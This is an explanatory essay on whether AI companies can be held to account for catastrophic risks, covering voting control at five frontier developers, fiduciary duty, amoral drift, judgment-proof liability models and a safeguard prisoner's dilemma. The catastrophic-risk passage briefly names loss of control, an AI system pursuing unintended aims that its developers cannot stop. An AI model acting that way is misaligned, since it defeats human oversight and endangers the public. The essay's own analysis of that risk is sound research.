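# Whether companies can be held to account for catastrophic AI risks their owners do not prioritise

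## How an AI company is owned and who decides what it risks

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Meta, and SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026. Corporate accountability for catastrophic AI risk concerns what, if anything, makes them give weight to dangers that would fall mainly on other people. A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event, up to and including human extinction, that kills many people or does billions of dollars or more in damage.

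Lawyers and economists disagree about what could make an AI company guard against catastrophic risks. The candidates include the conscience of the people in charge, the self-interest of owners, the legal duties of directors, specially designed boards, lawsuits and legislation. Some writers think that only force from outside the company has any effect, while others think a well-designed board can do much to reduce the risks. The dispute is about who decides what inside a company and who bears the loss when a decision goes badly.

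### What a corporation is

A corporation is a legal person, separate from the people who own it and work for it. It owns property, signs contracts, borrows money and answers lawsuits in its own name. Someone injured by an AI product may have a claim against the company that made it, but usually has none against its shareholders.

Shareholders put in money and receive shares. A share usually carries a claim on profits and a vote in electing the directors. Shareholders also vote on a few large matters, such as a merger or a change to the company's charter, but they do not manage the business, so even a majority of them cannot order the company to release or withdraw a model. The directors, who together form the board, appoint and dismiss the chief executive, approve the largest commitments and supervise the rest of the business. Officers such as the chief executive, the president and the finance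 chief run the company from day to day.

Most decisions about AI risk start with the officers, who decide how long to test a model, how to respond to a worrying result and who gets access. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusual ability in cybersecurity, and chose not to build image and video generators, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Both decisions gave up possible revenue, and officers can ordinarily make such decisions without asking shareholders. Directors who think the officers are running too much risk can overrule them or replace the chief executive. Shareholders who disagree with the directors can vote for different ones, sell their shares or, in some circumstances, sue.

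Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each. An investor who bought twelve paid $996 and can lose no more than that, whatever the company does. The company owes its debts in full, but it can pay only with what it has. On 30 September 2026 Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The victims of a disaster costing several trillion dollars would probably recover only a fraction of their losses, and they could not collect the rest from shareholders.

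Because directors handle other people's money, the law gives them a fiduciary duty to act with care and loyalty for the company and its shareholders. Care roughly means informing themselves before they decide, and loyalty means not using their position for their own gain. Directors of an ordinary corporation do not owe this duty to strangers who might die in an AI-enabled attack. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that American corporate law favours shareholders' returns when safety and profit conflict, above all in Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated. It also argues that, in practice, courts leave safety-minded managers a good deal of room. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's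 conduct.

A controlling shareholder is a person or group with enough votes to decide who sits on the board, whatever share of the company they own. Their share of the votes can differ from their share of the company when it issues classes of shares with different voting rights. If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder needs only slightly more than one eleventh of the shares, about 9.1%, for a majority of the votes. Musk owns far more of SpaceX than that. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) puts his share of the votes after its June listing at about 83.6%. Based on the share counts there and in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), he has a little under half of all shares, counting those that still depend on performance conditions.

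Whoever controls a company normally governs it indirectly, by choosing the directors who choose the chief executive. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and elects most of its board, works this way. It can remove directors but has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. At SpaceX, by contrast, only the holders of ten-vote shares can remove Musk as chief executive and chairman, and he holds more than nine tenths of those shares. The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk calls this provision uncommon (quoted in Wang and Binnie, 2026, *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*). If one of SpaceX's AI models alarmed its directors, they could argue with Musk but could not dismiss him without his own vote.

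### Losses to the company and losses to everyone else

Some risks threaten the company itself, such as a rocket failure, a product that sells badly or a regulator's fine. In its prospectus, SpaceX described the legal risk to its AI products and its social network X in terms of monetary penalties, higher costs, slower user growth and lost customers. Owners bear such losses, so they have a clear reason to want managers who prevent them.

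Other risks fall mostly on outsiders. These are externalities, harms that a company's activity causes to people who are neither its owners nor its customers, such as smoke from a factory. McDonnell and Rozenshtein rank AI's externalities by size. The smallest include bad health advice to a user and defamation of a third party, the middle ones include disinformation, surveillance and job loss, and the largest include weapons of mass destruction and AI agents that harm humanity by their own actions. (The user who gets bad health advice is a customer, so that example is not strictly an externality.) They also count external benefits, such as faster innovation, so a company can also harm the public by being too cautious.

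The main catastrophic risks here are large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and loss of human control. A model skilled at finding software flaws could help an attacker break into many hospitals, banks or power grids at once. A model with expert knowledge of biology could help someone make a weapon they could not have made alone. Loss of control means that an AI system acts on aims its developers did not intend and they can no longer stop it. The companies do not deny that dangers this large exist. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, named misuse and loss of control among the dangers, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A Reuters report carried by KSL cites the company's warning that its technology could kill up to 8 billion people.

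In each of these cases most of the harm falls on people outside the company. A hospital whose records a criminal has encrypted may have no contract with the developer of the criminal's tools, and a person who catches an engineered disease may never have used an AI model. At the offering price, Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion. If one of its models contributed to a disaster that cost $10 trillion, a figure chosen only for illustration, and destroyed the company's whole value, shareholders would bear about 11% of the loss and other people the remaining 89%. If the disaster instead cost $50 billion, the company could pay the entire bill, and its owners would have nearly as much reason as anyone else to prevent it, provided that a court made the company pay.

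Extinction is an unusual risk because the company's owners and executives would die too, which gives them a strong personal reason to be careful. But each of them stands to lose only their own life and the lives of people they love, while the enormous gains from success would go disproportionately to them. They might therefore accept a gamble that most of the other 8 billion people would refuse.

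### What "held to account" can mean

Holding a company to account can mean making it explain itself, making it pay for harm afterwards, or stopping it before the harm happens. A measure that achieves one of these may not help achieve the others.

Securities law already makes companies disclose a good deal, though mainly to investors. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic told prospective shareholders in its S-1 that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests. The commentator thezvi complains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the filing covers existential risk only briefly. Even full disclosure doesn't require a company to change what it does, so it is useful chiefly to people who have some other power, such as judges, regulators, directors and voters.

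Companies pay damages, fines or settlements after the harm has happened. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who raised the matter, according to The Straits Times. The prospect of paying can change conduct before any harm occurs, since managers who expect a bill that large have reason to spend money on avoiding it. This works only if victims are able to sue, there is proof of what caused their injury, and the defendant has enough money to pay. After an engineered pandemic, it could be that none of these conditions is met, and after extinction nobody would be left to sue.

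So only stopping the company beforehand is of much use against the very worst outcomes, and it is also the hardest of the three to arrange. Somebody has to learn of the danger in time, have the authority to block a training run or a release, and be willing to use it against people who stand to lose a lot of money. That person may be inside the company, such as a director, or outside it, such as a regulator or judge. Formal authority may not be enough. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he was back within a week.

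A company's own promise to hold back is valuable, but it is not accountability in any of the three senses. Amodei said on listing day that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." He may well mean it, but unless somebody else can enforce the promise, it depends on his conscience and that of his colleagues.

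### Who controls the main American developers

OpenAI is the only one of the five companies that remains private. Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* that Altman has delayed its listing until 2027. In November its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought it would be ready by then, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027* (2026). Google and Facebook both gave their founders extra votes before going public, and Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* compares this practice with Musk's arrangement. Anthropic's seven co-founders vote through an entity called Founder LLC, whose single share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. That leaves 49.9% for all ordinary shareholders together, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

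The position in December 2026 was as follows.

| Company | Legal form | Listed or private | Who holds the votes | Board committee with safety in its remit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation | Private | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors | Yes: a safety and security committee, which sits at the foundation |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation (Delaware) | Listed on Nasdaq since November 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; Founder LLC has 50.1% on other matters | Yes: a safety and risk committee |
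| Alphabet | Ordinary corporation | Listed on Nasdaq | Founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, with about half the votes between them | General risk only, through the audit and compliance committee |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Listed on Nasdaq | Mark Zuckerberg, with a majority | General risk only, through the audit and risk oversight committee |
| SpaceX | Ordinary corporation (Texas) | Listed on Nasdaq since June 2026 | Elon Musk, with about 83.6% after the listing | Unclear: the committees reported before listing were audit, and compensation and nominating |

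The last column needs care, because whether any committee can block a release depends on the powers the board has given it, whatever its name. When Anthropic filed to list, its committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL. For SpaceX, a guide to the directors published by WHBL lists expected chairs for an audit committee and for a compensation and nominating committee, but leaves open whether either would look at dangerous AI models. An audit committee can consider such a model as part of its general oversight of risk, but it usually deals with the accounts and the company's legal exposure, which concern harm to the company.

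Nasdaq also exempts companies under concentrated control, which it calls "controlled companies", from some requirements for independent directors. KSL reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominations and corporate governance committee. SpaceX plans to use such exemptions too. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, objected in a letter to SpaceX in June, and also criticised the lack of an expiry date for Musk's extra votes (CII, 2026). Shareholders can sue SpaceX only if they together hold at least 3% of its stock, worth about $53 billion at the offer price, according to Mint.

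Outside investors cannot outvote the insiders at Anthropic, Meta or SpaceX, and at Alphabet they would have to vote almost unanimously even to come close. None of the five companies therefore closely fits the familiar picture of scattered shareholders pressing a board for higher profits. The priorities of a few founders, trustees and foundation directors count most. They can give up profit for the sake of safety, or take a gamble that other shareholders dislike, without fear of losing a vote.

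Much of the commercial pressure on AI companies comes from bills they have to pay. Anthropic's contracts to buy or lease things, almost entirely computing and infrastructure, add up to roughly $895.4 billion, according to The Tech Portal. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within twelve months, slightly more than the company's annual revenue would be at its third-quarter rate.

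## The argument that a company has no conscience and responds only to incentives

Commitments on that scale give the people who run an AI company strong reasons to keep releasing and selling. Many critics conclude that appealing to a company's conscience is useless, and that only penalties and rules will make it careful. The idea is old. Edward Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor of England, reportedly doubted that a corporation could have a conscience, since it had "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". *No Soul to Damn* (Coffee, 1981) describes as probably apocryphal a version in which Thurlow added in a stage whisper that it ought to have both. Church courts excommunicated corporations until the thirteenth century, when Pope Innocent IV forbade it because a corporation had no soul to lose.

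Coffee, an American law professor, wrote about how judges sentence convicted companies. They cannot imprison a company, so they fine it. He argued that moderate fines do not deter, and that heavy ones pass through the company to people who are largely blameless, such as its shareholders.

The economist Milton Friedman also thought talk of a corporate conscience was confused, but this did not alarm him. In *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), he mocked businessmen who claim that business has a "social conscience". In his view, only people have responsibilities, and an executive's main one is to the owners, who generally want as much money as possible. Readers often forget his condition that the company must keep to the basic rules of society, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom". In his 1962 version, which Elrick and Thies quote, business must stay "within the rules of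 the game", meaning open and free competition without deception or fraud.

Friedman's condition matters a great deal for AI. A developer that openly takes a lawful gamble with other people's lives commits no fraud, so only ethical custom or a change in the law could rule the gamble out. Hart and Zingales (2017) point out in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* that Friedman never elaborated on ethical custom. His essay is therefore a poor defence of the AI industry, for which governments have yet to write many of the rules.

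In *The Corporation* (2004), the Canadian law professor Joel Bakan accepted much of Friedman's description but was appalled by it. He read the law as requiring directors to put shareholders' interests ahead of everyone else's, and he compared the resulting company to a psychopath, self-interested and without remorse. He thought executives could be decent people and still do at work what the institution required of them. Robert Hare, a psychologist whom Bakan had consulted about psychopathy, later objected in *Snakes in Suits* (2006, with Paul Babiak) that most companies would not fit the diagnosis.

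Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, applies the argument to AI developers. In 2023 he said that Google was behaving as responsibly as anyone could expect under capitalism, but that it was "legally obliged to maximize utility for its shareholders" (Royle, 2023, *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked*). Two years later he said in an interview that big companies are "legally required to try and maximize profits" (The Singju Post, 2025, *Godfather of AI*). In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on corporate responsibility*, he contrasted companies' "fiducial duty to try and maximize the profits for shareholders" with what he saw as the lack of any legal requirement not to wipe out human beings.

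As a statement of law this is too strong. Courts leave directors a good deal of room to give up profit, and laws against killing and negligence bind companies as well as people. But the argument can do without the legal claim. Bengio (2024), defending a Californian AI safety bill, relied only on the size of the rewards: when the incentives to pursue profit are so immense, nobody can count on companies to put safety first. In its general form the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

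1. A company feels no guilt.
2. Its owners and managers choose, pay and replace the people who work for it according to the company's goals.
3. So only consequences for the company change what it does.

### Whether a conscience requires feelings

A company has no nervous system, so it is hard to argue that it feels guilt. The legal scholar Albert Alschuler, quoted in CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017), thought that blaming a company made no more sense than blaming a dagger or a Chevrolet. Several philosophers think the comparison fails because a company, unlike a dagger, deliberates in meetings.

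Kenneth Goodpaster and John Matthews argued in *Can a Corporation Have a Conscience?* (1982) that moral responsibility consists mainly of two habits: thinking through aims, options and consequences before acting, and respecting other people by giving weight to the effects on them for their own sake. A company can build both into its routines, for instance by monitoring how its products affect people's health. On this view, an AI developer that tests each model for dangerous abilities and holds back those that have them is exercising something like a conscience, whether or not it has feelings.

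In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit gave three conditions for holding a group responsible. The group must face a moral choice, be able to understand and judge the options, and control which one it takes. They also argued that a group's judgments can differ from those of its members. Suppose three directors must decide whether to delay a model, and each would delay it only if the danger is serious, a delay would reduce the danger, and the company can afford to wait.

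| Director | Is the danger serious? | Would a delay reduce it? | Can the company afford it? | Vote on delaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | No | Against |
| Second | Yes | No | Yes | Against |
| Third | No | Yes | Yes | Against |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Against |

The board unanimously releases the model if it votes directly on whether to delay, but it delays if it votes on each reason and follows the majority. No director's opinion changes, so the outcome depends on how the board votes. This is part of List and Pettit's case for treating the group as an agent in its own right. They also worried that, if nobody can hold the group responsible, a serious harm may occur for which no individual is much to blame.

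A company can have a working conscience without feeling guilt, but a particular company may not have one, or may abandon it when acting on it becomes expensive. A company that is able to weigh other people's lives may still give them very little weight, and the people who set up a careful routine can usually abolish it.

### Whether the people inside can act on their own values

Pay and the fear of dismissal affect what people do at work. Coffee described large companies whose headquarters might tell each division to raise profits by 15% and leave the method to its manager, who knows that a replacement is waiting. He also described engineers so attached to a project that they suppress bad safety findings, and a chemical plant that dumped mercury in a river, apparently because its manager feared that the cost of compliance would close the plant. He thought most corporate crime starts at the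 lower and middle levels. This only partly fits AI developers, because people at the top usually decide whether to release a frontier model. But those people rely on test results from teams that may badly want the model released.

People who object strongly may leave the company. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Tribune's *AI eye-opener*. Resignations like his can warn the public, but they probably also leave a workforce that is more comfortable with the company's plans.

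Some managers act on their own values and keep their jobs. In lecture slides, Zingales (2019) gives the example of Ed Stack, who ran the American retailer Dick's Sporting Goods and restricted its gun sales. "I don't really care what the financial implication is," Stack said. He controlled most of the shareholders' votes, so nobody could replace him. A manager's conscience can evidently change what a company sells, though perhaps only when the manager's job is secure.

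The premise also leaves open what the company's goals are. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, notes that the leading AI companies all claim to benefit humanity. Anthropic's charter, for example, commits it to developing AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Choosing staff to fit the company's goals makes it more careful if the people in charge mean this and hire and promote accordingly, but the mission statement will make little difference to who gets promoted if they do not mean it.

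### How far consequences for the company reach

Common Dreams' *'Godfather of AI' Demands Strict Regulations to Stop Technology From Wiping Out* quotes Hinton calling government regulation the "only thing that can force those big companies" to do more safety research. In Mint's *AI could target humans to reduce carbon dioxide*, he says regulation should ensure that people who want to get rich from AI do so by helping others, which would leave the profit motive in place.

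The claim that companies respond only to incentives is hard to test, because a cynic can explain any act of restraint as long-term self-interest, leaving no evidence that could count against it. Anthropic gave up possible revenue when it limited access to Mythos Preview, for example, but it may also have avoided lawsuits and bad publicity. A weaker claim, that companies seldom make large and lasting sacrifices without outside pressure, is easier to test and more plausible.

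Coffee raised a different problem: penalising the company may not be enough to deter it. In the standard economic theory of deterrence, the penalty multiplied by the chance of conviction must exceed the gain from the offence. If a crime brings in $1 million and the chance of conviction is 25%, the fine must be more than $4 million. If the chance is 8%, the fine must be more than $12.5 million, which a company with only $10 million cannot pay. Coffee called this the deterrence trap. The problem could be far worse for AI. Suppose releasing a model early is worth $50 billion, and there is a 2% chance that a court would trace a disaster to the company and make it pay. The damages would have to exceed $2.5 trillion, more than twice what Anthropic's shares were worth at the offering price.

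Even a penalty the company can afford may not deter the person who makes the decision. Coffee imagined a manager who has a 50% chance of losing his job if he obeys the law and misses his profit target, but a 40% chance of being caught if he breaks the law. The manager might break the law even though the company would not want to take that risk. Coffee therefore recommended pursuing both the company and the individuals, often on the same evidence.

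### Amoral drift

So far the argument has taken the company's goals as given. Hart and Zingales asked what happens when a listed company's shareholders do care about other people. They defined amoral drift as market pressure pushing such a company into harmful conduct anyway.

In their example, with the figures read as millions of dollars, a company can run "clean", earning $100 million and harming nobody, or "dirty", earning $150 million and doing $60 million of damage to outsiders. Clean is better for society because dirty yields only $90 million after subtracting the damage. Each shareholder gives the damage some weight between zero and one, but only when they feel responsible for it. A shareholder votes for clean if that weight multiplied by $60 million exceeds the $50 million of lost profit, so the weight must be above five sixths. If most shareholders are that conscientious, the drift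 goes as follows, with bid prices chosen here for illustration.

1. Investors expect the board to run the company clean, so its shares are worth $100 million in total.
2. A bidder who cares only about money offers to buy all the shares at a price that values the company at $120 million. He announces that, once he has more than half, he will force out the remaining shareholders at a price that values it at $110 million.
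3. A small shareholder does better by selling in either case. If the bid fails, she has sold at the higher price and can buy back at the lower one. If it succeeds, she avoids the worse terms.
4. Her conscience hardly restrains her, because her few shares will almost certainly not decide the outcome and she does not feel responsible for it.
5. Nearly everyone sells. The bidder turns the company dirty and makes $30 million, although most of the shareholders would have voted against him.
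6. Directors who foresee such a bid turn the company dirty first, so that nobody can profit by replacing them.

There is no equally strong incentive to buy a dirty company and clean it up. A conscientious bidder would have to pay $150 million for a company that would be worth only $100 million once clean.

The mechanism depends on shareholders being scattered and on people feeling responsible for what they decide but not for what they merely let happen. Shareholders who asked what would happen if everyone sold would often refuse the bid. It also depends on takeover rules that have largely disappeared. Hart and Zingales acknowledge that Delaware's courts have made it hard to threaten shareholders with a much lower second price. Most boards can also use a "poison pill", a defence that in practice forces a bidder to win a vote, in which conscientious shareholders can say no. The economists think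 some drift remains because many directors and fund managers wrongly believe the law obliges them to maximise the share price. But Hart and Zingales also observe in *The New Corporate Governance* that some shareholders now push companies to do things that may lower it.

A takeover is impossible, or nearly so, at the big AI developers because insiders or a foundation control the votes. According to Board Agenda, the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita nevertheless used the term "amoral drift" for OpenAI in 2023, after Sam Altman's return, and argued that nobody had yet designed a company that could resist it. He concluded that governments would have to control catastrophic risks. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, also predicts drift at OpenAI and Anthropic, but attributes it to employees and suppliers with a stake in profits. Both may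 be right about the pressure, but it works through a different mechanism from the one Hart and Zingales modelled, so their proof does not support it.

### Founders who fear catastrophe and build anyway

When founders hold the votes, their values matter more than other shareholders'. Hart and Zingales list unequal voting rights as one way a founder can keep a company clean, but the same rights protect a founder who prefers to run it dirty.

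In their model, a founder chooses the clean option if the weight they give to damage is greater than the extra profit from the alternative divided by the damage. Suppose releasing a model quickly adds $20 billion in profit and a 1% chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected damage is $100 billion, so a founder who gives outsiders' losses even a quarter of the weight of the company's own will wait. A founder who mistakenly thinks the chance is only 0.1% will estimate the expected damage at $10 billion and release the model, as an indifferent founder would, even if they give outsiders' losses full weight.

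Several founders say they take the danger seriously. NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* reports that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all called for slower development in September 2026, but *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (Umoh, 2026) notes that they are still racing. Hinton's explanation, in NDTV Profit's *'Godfather Of AI' Accuses Altman, Musk And Zuckerberg Of Ignoring Risks*, is that Altman, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg understand the risks but would "rather have the money". This judgment of the three men's characters is in some tension with his claim that the law compels companies to behave this way, because if character is the problem, different leaders might behave better.

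The founders' usual defence is that someone less careful would build the technology if they did not. Hart and Zingales pose a similar problem for a company whose only rival has adopted a cheaper and more harmful method. If the company keeps its less harmful method, it may lose the whole market, and its rival will do the damage anyway. If it copies the rival, it may do less damage and make money. They leave open which choice is right. The founders' defence can be sincere, but it also serves their interests, and outsiders have trouble telling whether they mean it.

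One test of founders who blame their competitors is whether they accept rules that would also bind those competitors, since such rules remove most of the excuse. Hinton told NDTV that companies say they want regulation but generally oppose any particular proposal. This is only his impression, and a company may have good reasons to resist a badly drafted law. Still, a founder who keeps opposing workable rules for the whole industry has little basis for blaming competitors.

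Even a sincere conscience might not favour caution. Hendrycks (2026) warns in *Suicidal Compassion* that some utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about. Founders with other values could still retire, sell their shares or die. Hart and Zingales think every founder eventually loses control, and whoever holds the votes next may value outsiders' lives differently.

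## Why a company can profit from a risk that costs society more

A founder who cared nothing for outsiders would still want to avoid a disaster that ruined the company. How careful the founder would be depends on how much the owners could lose compared with how much damage the company could do. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), by the economist Steven Shavell, analyses what happens when people or companies are judgment-proof, meaning that they cannot pay in full for the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 who risks doing $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as costing $30,000, because that is all they can lose. Shavell also imagined an electricity company with $100 million in assets that decides to build a nuclear plant, although an accident there could cause billions of dollars in losses.

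### How the model works

In the model, a company spends x on precautions. The chance of a disaster is p(x), which falls as x rises, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. If the disaster happens, it does harm H. Society bears the cost of the precautions as well as the harm, so the best level of care is the one that minimises

x + p(x)·H

The company has assets A. Under strict liability, whoever causes harm must pay for it whether or not they were careless. A company that cares only about money then minimises

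x + p(x)·min(H, A)

where min(H, A) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If the company could pay for everything, the two formulas would be identical and self-interest would lead it to the right amount of care. If H is larger than A, the company ignores all the harm above A and stops spending too soon.

An extra dollar spent on care benefits society if it reduces the expected harm from a disaster by more than a dollar, but it benefits the company only if it reduces the owners' own expected loss by more than a dollar. If a disaster would cost $5 trillion, society should spend another $1 billion on care whenever that lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.02 percentage points. Owners with $100 billion at stake would want the same spending to lower the chance by more than 1 percentage point. Shavell showed that a company with very little to lose takes no care, and that above some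 level of assets, a company takes more care the more assets it has.

### A safeguard worth $25 billion that owners refuse

Suppose a safeguard for an AI model costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a $5 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The figures are invented, and the example assumes that a disaster would certainly cost the owners everything they have at stake.

| | Society | Owners with $100 billion at stake | Owners with $1.5 trillion at stake |
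|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $5 trillion | $100 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Expected loss without the safeguard | $50 billion | $1 billion | $15 billion |
| Expected loss with the safeguard | $25 billion | $0.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Value of the safeguard | $25 billion | $0.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Worth buying for $1 billion? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Worth buying for $10 billion? | Yes | No | No |

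Owners with $100 billion at stake would refuse a $1 billion safeguard because it would save them only $0.5 billion. Owners with $1.5 trillion at stake would accept it because it would save them $7.5 billion, but they would still refuse it if it cost $10 billion, even though society would gain $25 billion.

So the profit motive alone can lead a very valuable company to take cost-effective precautions. Anthropic's owners have about $1.1 trillion at stake at the offering price, so they would pay up to $5.5 billion for this safeguard. If the shares lost nine tenths of their value, the safeguard would be worth only $0.55 billion to the owners, and they would no longer buy it. An AI company in financial trouble may therefore be more dangerous than a prosperous one with the same technology and managers.

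The same calculation applies to the decision whether to release the AI model at all. Suppose the release would bring $10 billion in benefits, all of it profit for the owners. Even with the safeguard, the expected harm is $25 billion, so the world would be better off without the release. Owners with $100 billion at stake will still release the model without the safeguard, because they expect to lose only $1 billion. Owners with $1.5 trillion at stake will buy the safeguard and also release the model, because the $10 billion profit exceeds the $8.5 billion they expect the safeguard and the remaining risk to cost them.

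Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took less care than the law required, and Shavell found that the problem is milder in that case. If courts treated any company that had installed the safeguard as careful enough, installing it would remove the company's whole expected liability, while under strict liability it would only halve it. Owners with more than $100 billion at stake would buy the $1 billion safeguard, compared with $200 billion under strict liability. Those with $1.5 trillion at stake would pay even $10 billion for it, to avoid an expected loss of $15 billion. But this depends on courts knowing which safeguards a careful developer would have used, which is hard in a field where developers themselves disagree. A negligence rule also does not discourage a careful company from releasing a model that nobody should release.

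For simplicity, Shavell assumed that care takes effort but none of the company's money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* (MacMinn, 2002) examines the difference between care that costs money and care that does not. The difference hardly matters here, because owners who start with $100 billion and spend $1 billion on the safeguard still have $99 billion to lose. The safeguard then saves them $505 million instead of $500 million. The difference would matter more for a small company that had to spend most of its money on safety, because some of that money would otherwise have gone to the victims.

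Punitive damages after a catastrophe would add nothing because the company could not pay them, as Coffee argued. Shavell's remedies included compulsory insurance, minimum asset requirements and direct safety regulation, though he thought each imperfect.

### A rival who gains from any delay

Now suppose that two competing developers, North and South, each have $1.5 trillion at stake and can each buy the $1 billion safeguard. The safeguard is worth $7.5 billion to each company's owners, a net gain of $6.5 billion. But installing it takes a few months. If only one company installs it, that company loses customers and $10 billion of future profit to its rival. The table shows each company's gain or loss compared with neither using the safeguard.

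| | South uses the safeguard | South skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **North uses the safeguard** | North +$6.5 billion, South +$6.5 billion | North −$3.5 billion, South +$10 billion |
| **North skips it** | North +$10 billion, South −$3.5 billion | Both 0 |

North does better by skipping the safeguard whatever South does. If South uses it, North can make $10 billion by skipping it instead of $6.5 billion by using it. If South skips it, North avoids losing $3.5 billion by skipping it too. South is in the same position, so both skip it, although each would be $6.5 billion better off if both used it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. Society loses much more than the companies do, $24 billion for each safeguard they skip.

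Competition does not always have this effect. If being the only one to wait cost a company less than $6.5 billion in lost profit, both companies would use the safeguard without an agreement. The outcome therefore depends largely on how much a few months' lead is worth. It is worth a lot if customers stay with the first company to release a model, or if the leader can use its models to build better ones faster, but little if customers switch whenever a better model comes out.

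The table assumes that a disaster at one company does not hurt the other. In practice it might ruin both, for example if governments reacted by banning the technology. Each company would then gain another $7.5 billion from its rival's safeguard, so the two safeguards together would be worth $14 billion to each. But either company could still gain $3.5 billion by skipping its own. Fear of a shared disaster gives companies more reason to want an agreement, but no more reason to slow down alone. This may explain how rival chief executives could sincerely call for slower development while they keep racing.

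A rule that fined any company more than $3.5 billion for skipping the safeguard would make both companies use it. The fine is tiny compared with the $5 trillion at risk, and both companies could easily pay it because a regulator would collect it before any disaster. But the rule works only if someone can check whether the safeguard is in place, and if it covers every serious competitor, including foreign ones. Two companies that expect to compete for years might keep their safeguards without a law, if each threatens to drop its own when the other does. The threat is weak if either company believes that winning the current round would decide the whole race.

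### What polluters and bankers did when they had less to lose

Because no AI catastrophe has happened to test the model on, economists have looked at older industries where a change in the law suddenly reduced how much someone could lose.

In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel (2021) studied American factories after the Supreme Court's 1998 ruling in United States v. Bestfoods. A 1980 law, usually called Superfund, lets the government make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, but large bills often go partly unpaid. Lyondell Chemical, for example, faced a $4.8 billion claim and filed for bankruptcy, and the government recovered only a fraction of the claim. The Bestfoods case concerned whether a parent company must pay for the clean-up when the factory belongs to a subsidiary (a company the parent owns) that cannot pay.

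Before 1998, a parent company's liability for its subsidiary depended on where the subsidiary's factory was. Federal courts in some regions made the parent pay if it controlled the subsidiary or could have done so. Courts elsewhere made it pay only in rare cases, such as fraud. In 1998 the US Supreme Court ruled that ordinary supervision of a subsidiary did not make a parent liable. Parents in the stricter regions then faced less liability, while little changed for the others.

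Akey and Appel compared factories in the two kinds of region between 1994 and 2003. Their records covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 factories each, which let them compare factories with the same parent and factories using the same chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, the affected factories put about 5–9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others. They also cut back by 15–17% on pollution-reducing changes to their equipment and production processes. Output and employment barely changed, so the extra pollution seems to have come from less care rather than more production. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries closer to insolvency, as the model predicts. It was also stronger when the parent was near financial distress, or when its executives' pay rewarded share-price volatility.

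Shares of the most exposed parent companies beat the market by about 1% around the hearing in the case, so investors seem to have understood what was at stake.

The study has weaknesses. The factories reported their own emissions, though false reports carry penalties. Factories in the affected regions had been doing more to prevent pollution before the ruling, which fits the theory but also means they had more prevention work to cut. And the government may have become less willing to pursue nearly insolvent subsidiaries, in which case part of the effect came from weaker enforcement. Still, comparing factories with the same owner rules out many of the usual alternative explanations, and chance alone is unlikely to have produced the effect just where the theory predicts it.

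The effect was also modest, a 5–9% rise in pollution, probably because other laws still regulated factories while they were operating. AI developers work under fewer such rules, so a change in what they stand to lose could affect their behaviour more. Corporate structure could matter too. SpaceX's rockets and satellites could in principle help to pay for the damage from a disaster caused by its AI division, but much less so if a separate subsidiary ran the models and courts treated the subsidiary's liabilities as its own.

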